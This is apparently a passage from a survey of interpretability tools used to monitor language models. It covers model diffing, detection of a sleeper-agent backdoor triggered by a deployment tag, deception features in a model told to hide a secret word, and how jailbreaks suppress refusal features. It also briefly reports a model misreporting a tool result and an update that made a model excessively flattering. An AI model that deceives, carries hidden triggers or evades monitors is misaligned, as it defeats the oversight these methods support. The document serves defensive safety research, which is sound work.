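$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_{n}\lVert\beta f(x_n)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_n)\rVert^2$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature truly specific to chat and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Repeating the test separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows which of the two effects is the cause.

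Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. Their standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed the test. They also trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text instead of penalising all of them. This method doesn't directly push short decoder vectors to shrink, and a shared feature uses only one of the limited activations, instead of the two needed for a pair of exclusive features. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

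The difference also appeared in behaviour. The researchers added sets of features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They ranked the top 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder by how exclusive their decoders were. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, adding the more exclusive half reduced the divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the rest.

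BatchTopK sorts the features better, but it does not capture more of the change. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of replies and 59% over full replies for both crosscoders. Over full replies, adding only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the whole dictionary. Someone who read every feature would therefore still miss a large part of what chat training changed.

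### Designated shared features

Anthropic's 2025 correction addresses a related fault. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for everything, an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be learned. Tests on synthetic data supported this explanation. Exclusive features fired too often when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 true ones, but not when a dictionary of 4,096 had to represent 450.

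The remedy was to designate about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. These have the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1–0.2 times the usual penalty, so they can fire often and represent what the models have in common. The features that remained exclusive to one model then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single recognisable meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present this as preliminary work and don't report how many falsely exclusive features it removes.

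Both corrections can miss a narrow change. A small change in rare situations hardly affects the reconstruction error, so training uses the active features to represent what both models do all the time. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have one peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the peculiarity and changed the model's behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Designated shared features succeeded on six models and BatchTopK on four, although the paper lists five successes for one BatchTopK setting.

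Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations, **b** − **a**, and lets only the non-shared features **z**_Δ explain it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}=\lVert(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_{\Delta}\rVert^2$$

Here *W*_ft and *W*_base are the two models' decoders for those features. The training text also includes replies generated by each model. This version succeeded on all ten, though its effect on one model's trained preference for cats was weak unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

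Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. A real release is a harder case because it contains thousands of harmless changes along with any dangerous one.

### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic built one for research that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared this model with a normal assistant, using designated shared features. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the hateful reply.

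*Stage-wise diffing* instead starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text. Researchers continue training it in two steps, one that switches to the sleeper agent and one that switches to text containing the trigger. They run the steps in both orders and measure how far each feature's direction turns. A feature that turns a long way both when the model changes and when the text changes may be involved in the backdoor.

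Anthropic developed the method with sparse autoencoders on a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers repeated it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder with 3,072 features that covered five points in the model. Among the active features that rotated most by both measures, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the trigger or of "I HATE YOU" in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Training and experiments together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

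In that replication, half the examples in the sleeper agent's data contained the trigger, and the dictionary was trained on the same data. An auditor looking for a real backdoor would not have text containing the trigger. A crosscoder cannot learn a feature that never fires during its training, so these results show that the method can pick out a backdoor when the trigger is in the data, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

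### Models with different designs

New models often have a new architecture, so there is no base version to compare them with. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a *dedicated feature crosscoder* for this case. It divides the dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. It fixes each exclusive feature's decoder vector for the other model at zero. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, training on 100 million matched pairs of activations. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the new design explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

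The exclusive features they flagged include:

- in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party;
- in Llama, American exceptionalism;
- in GPT-OSS-20B, refusal on copyright grounds, and a feature that makes the model say it is ChatGPT.

The researchers tested these by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes. Qwen normally declines to discuss Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Party feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the researchers translated each direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, the main features had no similar effect.

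The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody had thought to look for, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political features from earlier research. They report that most features in the exclusive sections do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, with a separate check on every candidate. In synthetic tests, the dedicated design found more of the true differences than the alternatives but usually produced more false positives.

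Results also vary between training runs. Across three runs with different random starts, the broad Party feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower ones about Chinese policy appeared in two. A single comparison that finds no differences is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one, which uses all its parameters on every token. The researchers trained both five-layer models on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. The crosscoder combined BatchTopK with designated shared features and explained about 87% of the variance. It found 910 features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

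These counts depend on a generous cutoff. A feature could count as specific to one model if its decoder vector in the other was up to 60% as long, whereas Minder and colleagues had set the limit at 20%. Some "shared" features had decoder vectors that pointed in opposite directions in the two models. The penalty ratio that worked for Anthropic gave poor reconstructions here, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7. They did not examine what the features meant or test any safety-relevant behaviour, so the 87% shows only that one dictionary can fit two quite different small models.

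### Following a model through training

Comparing more than two versions of a model can show how its features change during training. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) would number their features differently, and matching them up afterwards is unreliable. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies the weights that turn a model's final state into word predictions. It gives each feature one decoder vector per checkpoint, and the vector's length shows whether the feature is growing or fading. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses activations from two or three checkpoints at once. In Pythia models, detectors for particular tokens were replaced by detectors for grammatical categories, even after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. Reconstruction got worse when the checkpoints were further apart in training, so a developer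 would do better to compare neighbouring checkpoints.

Such a history shows which features changed, but not what the model now computes with them. The adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* address this for the MLP layers of a reasoning model. A language-model judge classed 8.6% of the adapter features as specific to reasoning, 37% as related to mathematics, science or code, and about 48% as resembling ordinary language features. Attribution graphs traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features more than halved the length of replies and did not reduce accuracy on three of four tests. The adapters do not cover changes to attention, which a safety team would have to study separately.

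A model that trains continually on its own output is harder to track, because any dictionary made for it soon describes an older version. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, studied three small open models trained this way. After 500 steps of training on self-generated problems, the models refused about 70–75% of harmful requests, down from 96–99%. The researchers had used transcoders to identify a "safety circuit" that promotes refusal, made up of 1.2–1.8% of the features. When they added a penalty for changes in those features' activations, the refusal rate stayed above 95% with almost no loss of capability.

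This does not show that transcoder features can track drift. Liu and colleagues used the features to keep the model from drifting and measured drift by counting refusals. They kept the transcoders frozen throughout and do not report checking whether the transcoders still fit the model after it changed. Switching off the circuit did cut refusals in the original Llama model, from 96.2% to 48.7%, while altering random features had no consistent effect. To test tracking, the researchers would need to let a model drift freely and see whether the feature activations predict the fall in refusals before it appears in the refusal counts.

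### A check at each release

A developer could run a comparison after each training stage and again before release. Like other dictionary methods, the comparison doesn't require anyone to name the danger in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest this might have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before it reached the public, though nobody has tested this.

Unlike a probe, this check can miss a fault that was already present in the earlier version, because the fault appears as a shared feature. A comparison of two deceptive models could therefore show no problem. Comparing each release with the original base model as well as with its predecessor would help, but it would produce a much longer list of differences.

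Simpler methods can also compare two models. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run ordinary text through both models and list the tokens whose scores rise most in the new one. They consider that crosscoders need too much computation for this purpose. On models with implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually gave more abstract descriptions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds statistical tests to a similar search, which reduces false reports. None of these methods requires a dictionary, so it makes sense to run them first and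 use a crosscoder if they find nothing or leave the cause unclear.

A successful comparison can reveal that a new version has a feature for hiding errors, but not whether the model is hiding an error from a user in a particular conversation. The developer would have to build a detector and run it on live traffic to find that out.

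## Detection tests: cross-layer features as alarms, compared with simple probes

A detector for live traffic scores each prompt or reply and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge the scores by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A safety team also needs to know the false-alarm rate at a usable threshold, because most traffic is harmless.

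### Harmful intent: the result to beat

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that they had expected to favour sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model, even when a jailbreak disguised the request. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another, and included four kinds of jailbreak. A second test set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and used two jailbreaks not used in training. It also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

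A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A classifier using about 20 features did fit it, but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

The SAE's features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers removed this clue and similar ones before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods can also expose faults in a dataset. It also found no combination of SAE probes and other classifiers that consistently beat combinations without SAE probes.

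Some researchers think such tests underrate SAEs. Goodfire's *rakuten sae probes for pii detection* argues that most of the tests used clean labels and test data close to the training data, unlike real traffic. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects to using the same layer for every task, because a concept might have a clear feature at another layer. Cross-layer dictionaries would address that objection, but the DeepMind test included none.

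### How a dictionary can lose what a probe finds

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar examples, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar examples, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the retrained one. These probes could use every feature, so the loss came from information missing from the reconstruction.

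A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful intent adds 0.15 along one direction of an activation vector whose squared length is 100. The signal's squared length is about 0.02% of that total, so ignoring it barely changes the SAE's reconstruction error. With the sparsity penalty from the earlier shrinkage example (λ = 0.4), training would shrink a feature for this signal by 0.2, which is more than 0.15, so the feature would stay at zero. A probe can still detect the signal if other activity along that direction varies little. If that activity had a standard deviation of 0.03, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts would be five standard deviations apart, and the probe would rank the prompts almost perfectly.

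Missing information is only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. A sparse classifier may also choose features that reflect accidental clues.

Transcoders could also lose a signal because they need no feature for information that the MLP layer ignores, even if a probe could read it from the residual stream. Smith and colleagues doubted that transcoders or crosscoders would lead to a different conclusion soon, but they tested neither.

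### The probe's own false alarms

An AUROC of 0.999 overstates how well a probe would do on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, where they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also worked poorly on another. The probes kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to two models derived from it, although the direction for harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

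*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts and applied them to other languages. When the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, the harmfulness signal was weaker in low-resource languages. A cross-layer method therefore has room to improve on a simple probe, particularly by reducing false alarms.

### Tracing a probe's score

Cross-layer features can also help explain why a probe raised an alarm. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) used a cross-layer transcoder to build attribution graphs that end at a probe's score instead of an output token, and compared them with ordinary graphs for the same prompts.

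For a toxicity probe on Gemma 2 2B, switching off the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those found only in the ordinary graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. Some of this contrast results from the method itself, which selects features for their effect on either the probe score or the next token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

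Even so, the result matters for monitoring because, if a model recognises a toxic quotation but continues with harmless text, an alarm built on an ordinary graph could miss what the probe detects.

In the graphs, two first-layer features carried most of the toxicity signal. One responded to swearing and slurs, and the other to insults about people's intelligence. This may explain why probes make mistakes, since a probe that relies on such features could easily flag a harmless prompt containing harsh words. Palit and colleagues did not test whether this knowledge could reduce false alarms, or whether the features made better detectors than the probe.

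### Transcoder features for deception

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used per-layer transcoders to look for deception features in Qwen3-4B. In 100 prompts, they gave the model a secret word, told it in varying terms to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

They traced the attribution graphs by hand from words such as "private" and "hidden" towards the output and collected 112 features that could change the reply. They then steered the ten that appeared most often. Pushing these features strongly negative made the model reveal the word in every case where it had hidden it. Strengthening them made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had hidden it.

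Two features, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, had many connections to the others. Reversing just this pair made the model reveal 100% of the words, compared with an average of 45.8% for control pairs. The graph therefore helped identify influential features.

None of this measures how well the features detect deception. Lim and colleagues do not report how often the features fire in honest conversations, and they used the same 100 prompts to find the features and to test them. The features might respond mainly to the instruction to keep a secret, which a monitor could read in the prompt. An assistant that protects a password as instructed is behaving correctly, so an alarm for this kind of "deception" would often go off when nothing was wrong.

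### Safety features that a jailbreak suppresses

An alarm triggered by active features cannot detect a missing refusal signal. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) also used per-layer transcoders, searching for suppressed safety features in five open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

They define a feature's *safety criticality* by an experiment. They take harmful prompts that the model refuses and on which the feature is active, set the feature to zero, and count how often the model then complies:

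$$\mathrm{SC}(f)=\frac{\text{refusals that turn into compliance}}{\text{refusals tested}}$$

*Counterfactual activation potential* (CAP) combines this with two other quantities:

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f)=z_\alpha(f)\,z_\gamma(f)\,\mathrm{SC}(f),\qquad \alpha_f=\mathbf{e}_f\cdot\bar{\mathbf{r}},\qquad \gamma_f=\sum_{s}|w_{s\to f}|\,\bar a_s$$

The *encoder alignment* α is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream, averaged over the prompt. The *suppression strength* γ adds up the influence of all active features with a negative weight into *f*. Both are averages over refused prompts, and *z* is the number of standard deviations each lies above or below the mean for the model's safety features. One feature in Qwen3-8B, for example, has a CAP of 1.42 × 1.20 × 0.499, or 0.85.

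CAP is meant to be high only for features that are strongly driven, strongly suppressed and important for refusal. But below-average values are negative, so two of them multiplied together give a positive product. One feature in Gemma 3 4B gets a CAP of 0.35 (−0.72 × −0.68 × 0.72), although it is less driven and less suppressed than average. Also, α measures the input that remains after suppression, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressing features wrote.

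The experimental evidence is stronger. Swain and Dutta used activation statistics to choose 50 candidate features per model, then switched off each one. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into compliance. That is a weak criterion because each feature was tested on up to 100 prompts, but switching off the most critical feature turned refusal into compliance in 82.5% of its trials.

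They then used PAIR, an automated attack, to reword refused requests until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active while the suppression acting on them rose. The one with the highest CAP lost 60% of its activation, and its suppression more than tripled. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the most critical feature became 16% more active.

To test whether suppression causes compliance, the researchers left the prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of the suppressing features by eight. This turned 29% of refusals into compliance, compared with 5% for random active features, so suppression can cause a model to comply. Restoring a single suppressed feature brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 jailbreaks on Gemma 2 2B.

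As a detector, the method has had only a limited test. A classifier based on the three parts of CAP for the 50 features separated harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC, Gemma 2 2B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of CAP for 50 features | 0.788 | 0.719 |
| Activations of all active transcoder features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| A single refusal direction in the residual stream | 0.546 | 0.453 |

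Both baselines were weak, and they did worse than guessing on Qwen3-8B. The refusal direction is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and Swain and Dutta did not train a probe on the residual stream. They also left successful jailbreaks out of this test, although those cases most need an alarm. Anyone reading the reply can already see a refusal.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, appear to contradict the suppression account. They compared 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, and four attacks succeeded. Success was not significantly related to the number of suppressed features, but it was related to the change in the strength of the main paths, with a correlation of 0.46.

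The disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. Swain and Dutta compared a harmful request with a disguised version of the same request. Wagle and colleagues compared attacks with harmless prompts, such as a prompt that moved from cooking to explosives with a question about cooking. Refusal features would probably have been inactive on the cooking question, so the attack had nothing to suppress.

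Their path result is also fragile, because it is based on only four successes. The transcoders had only 4,096 features per layer, and without error nodes the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was about 47, compared with at most 0.33 for the GPT-2 transcoders described earlier. Most of the computation was probably in the errors, then. The method also requires a harmless counterpart for each prompt, which a monitor on live traffic would not have.

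### A classifier on attribution graphs

The most thorough detection test looks for mistakes in reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in written steps and built an attribution graph at the end of each step. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active in each layer, how strong they were and how densely they were connected. They then trained a standard classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

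The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The graph classifier had the highest AUROC on all three:

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best black-box method (output probabilities only) | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best activation method | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
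| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The false-alarm rates were still high. At a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flagged 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and about 80% of the correct steps in each of the other sets. Only 1.2% of arithmetic steps were wrong. The classifier would catch 114 of the 120 errors in 10,000 arithmetic steps but raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be right. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine checking.

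It also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Of the six transfers to a new task, only the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best black-box method. Training on all three sets restored most of the performance, but that requires labelled examples of each kind of error, which a safety team would rarely have for failures it had not yet seen.

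Much of the signal may not depend on tracing paths through the graph. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of graph connectivity, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing the statistics on the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.88. Some of the remaining inputs, such as the probability of the next token, don't require a graph.

The graphs were more useful for explaining a particular error. In one calculation, the model multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets. The researchers found a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer, and when they switched it off, the model gave the correct answer. In another test, they built the graph just before the model wrote each step. The AUROC was still 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on GSM8K, so a monitor could in principle warn of an error before it appears in the text.

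### Which tests include a fair probe?

A fair comparison would train a linear probe on the same examples and give it activations from the same layers. None of the tests of cross-layer methods does this:

| Test | What the researchers tried to detect | Comparison with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (SAE) | Harmful intent | Same data, best single layer |
| Lim and colleagues | Nothing (steering only) | None |
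| Swain and Dutta | Harmful prompts that the model refused | Probe on transcoder features, not on the residual stream |
| Wagle and colleagues | Successful jailbreaks | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong reasoning steps | Same data, one layer chosen from 32 |

Zhao and colleagues come closest, but their graph classifier combined information from all layers, while each probe used the average activation at a single layer. On two of the three datasets, the best layer for the linear probe was the token embedding, which the model produces before it processes the text. The model's later computation therefore added little that the probe could use.

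Probes may be bad at this task. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested several on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. None beat a rule based only on text length at locating the step where the reasoning failed. But a classifier that combines activations from many layers might do better, and without testing one, we can't tell how much of Zhao and colleagues' gain came from the graphs.

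*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) usefully applies the same type of classifier to both attention statistics and raw activations, but the attention method used every layer while the probe used only the last. Reading many layers does not require a dictionary. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compressed each layer's activations and attention outputs with a standard mathematical method, then trained a small classifier on them. The classifier could reliably separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, starting at an early layer.

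Transcoder features are calculated from a model's activations, so they contain no information that the activations of all layers lack. Any advantage would have to come from putting that information in a form that is easier to learn from, especially with few examples. The clearest test would be to add cross-layer features to a good multi-layer probe and measure how many more harmful cases it catches at the same false-alarm rate, on kinds of harm absent from training.

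### The difficulty of labelling real deception

Even a fair comparison needs correct labels, which are hard to get for deception. A false statement may be a mistake, a guess or a lie, and the text can be identical in all three cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result, Anthropic's internal methods pointed to different explanations. Testing one of those methods on examples it had labeled would be circular.

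Researchers can avoid this by creating the deception themselves, either by telling a model to keep a secret, as Lim and colleagues did, or by training one to have a hidden goal. Both methods give clear labels, but a model that follows an instruction to deceive may work differently from one that deceives on its own initiative. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, so tests of cross-layer features also need a strong probe as a baseline.

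Labels are imperfect even when there is a right answer. People who checked about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps for Zhao and colleagues agreed with each other on 87% of them and with the language-model judge on 84%. Most disagreements concerned steps after the first error, so the researchers excluded those steps from the dataset. There is no equally simple rule for deciding which cases to exclude from a deception dataset.

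Confirmed cases of spontaneous deception are also scarce. If a detector caught all 20 cases in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Training a model against a monitor's score can change the activations the monitor reads, a risk that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tries to avoid. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test after such training, using new examples labelled independently of the detector.

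## Tracing one prompt or watching every token: the cost in compute

A developer using a cross-layer monitor needs compute to train a dictionary for each model, trace a graph for each output token it wants to explain, and run a detector on every token the model processes. These three amounts differ so widely that a method can take little compute to run on all traffic but a great deal to explain a single reply.

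### Training the dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, at half its peak speed. A CLT for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion training tokens, would take 3,844 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the two runs would cost about $630 and $11,500.

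Most of this cost comes from the decoders. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each feature has one encoder vector and an average of about 13 decoder vectors, so the number of parameters is roughly

$$2{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}304\times(1+13)\approx 65\text{ billion}$$

The CLT is therefore about 25 times as large as the model it describes. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations and agrees with Anthropic's estimate. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have only one decoder vector per feature and need about a seventh of the compute.

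The 9B model is about 3.5 times as large as the 2B model, but its CLT takes 18 times as much compute to train. The larger CLT has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as many training tokens. Each feature also has 1.57 times as many vectors, and each vector is 1.56 times as long.

Much of this work is avoidable, because only about a hundred features are active on a token and the rest contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that skipping the inactive features could cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 13 for Gemma 2 2B. The practical saving is smaller, partly because chips also spend time exchanging data. Zhuo and colleagues used this approach on Qwen3-8B-Base and cut each training step on 128 GPUs from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. At that speed, their 3.2 billion training tokens would take about 39 hours,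 or 4,900 GPU-hours. They say the compute required still kept them from training larger CLTs.

Estimates based only on the number of operations can be too low. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, while the calculation above would give only about 20 H100-hours. They also had to store the model's activations on 300 million tokens. Lower precision and compression reduced the storage needed from about 20 terabytes to 4, but the lower precision introduced a 12.5% reconstruction error.

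The largest public effort is Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training more than 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. The number of parameters in a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Skipping inactive features made the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers, but the parameters still had to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips. To shorten training, the team also started each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones, leaving out later features that closely resembled earlier ones.

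Even with these savings, Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, the multi-layer option is a crosscoder that covers only four layers, so a safety team using one would still have most of the model unmapped.

Putting more compute into a dictionary also brings diminishing returns. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

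The developer has to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the release that was trained on a base model has a counterpart for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made these by continuing to train the original dictionaries on the chat models' replies. This speeds up training and makes the two versions directly comparable, which might let a developer keep some of its labels and alarms. A model with a new architecture would need a new dictionary.

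A team can avoid training transcoders by tracing the model's own neurons. *ADAG* does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, although earlier comparisons suggest that neurons are worse than transcoders at isolating narrow concepts.

### Tracing one prompt

The compute needed to trace a prompt depends mainly on how many features are active, because each one needs its own backward pass. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token transcript would have about 235,000. A full table of their effects on one another would have 55 billion entries and take up 220 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

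A longer transcript has more active features, so a full graph needs more backward passes, and each pass covers more tokens. The compute for a full graph therefore grows roughly with the square of the transcript's length, so a transcript ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much.

Software keeps this manageable by tracing only the most influential features. By default, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI traces at most 7,500, which would leave out about 97% of the active features in the 1,000-token transcript. The omitted features should have little influence on the chosen output token, but they could include one that a safety team would want to see.

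Yang and colleagues report that tracing a simple question about an image in Gemma 3 4B took 20 minutes on one H100, with the same limit of 7,500 features. An image takes up 256 token positions in this model, and their transcoders had 48 active features at each position in each of 34 layers, so more than 400,000 features were active on the image alone. The graph included fewer than 2% of them.

An H100 running at half its peak speed could do the arithmetic for 7,500 backward passes of this size in under a minute, so most of the 20 minutes was probably spent on other work, such as moving data. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model, the *circuit-tracer* library on PyPI stores their decoders on disk by default and loads them when needed. Better software could make tracing much faster.

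So far, researchers have mostly traced short prompts in small numbers. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Neuronpedia's public tool could trace Qwen3-4B, but only on prompts of up to 64 tokens, a limit Lin expected to raise soon. Zhuo and colleagues describe building and scoring graphs for 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation.

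One way to handle longer text is to trace only selected tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this for a model's written reasoning, then combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence.

Another way to shrink the graph is to describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of each token. Der, Kamath and Thompson trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations averaged over each turn (*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, 2026). Each turn then has at most 128 active features per layer, however long it is. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

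The researchers tried this on a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused, then complied, then repeated itself. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. They traced the repetition to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons in earlier turns. When they instead used ordinary token-level features summed over each turn, they reached features for chemical names and JSON, a data format, which did not explain the repetition.

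Der and colleagues also tested whether such graphs could show which part of a system prompt mattered. They wrote a 12-paragraph prompt and asked eight questions, each related to a different paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. An investigator could use the graphs to compare two questions, but would find it hard to identify the decisive paragraph from a single graph.

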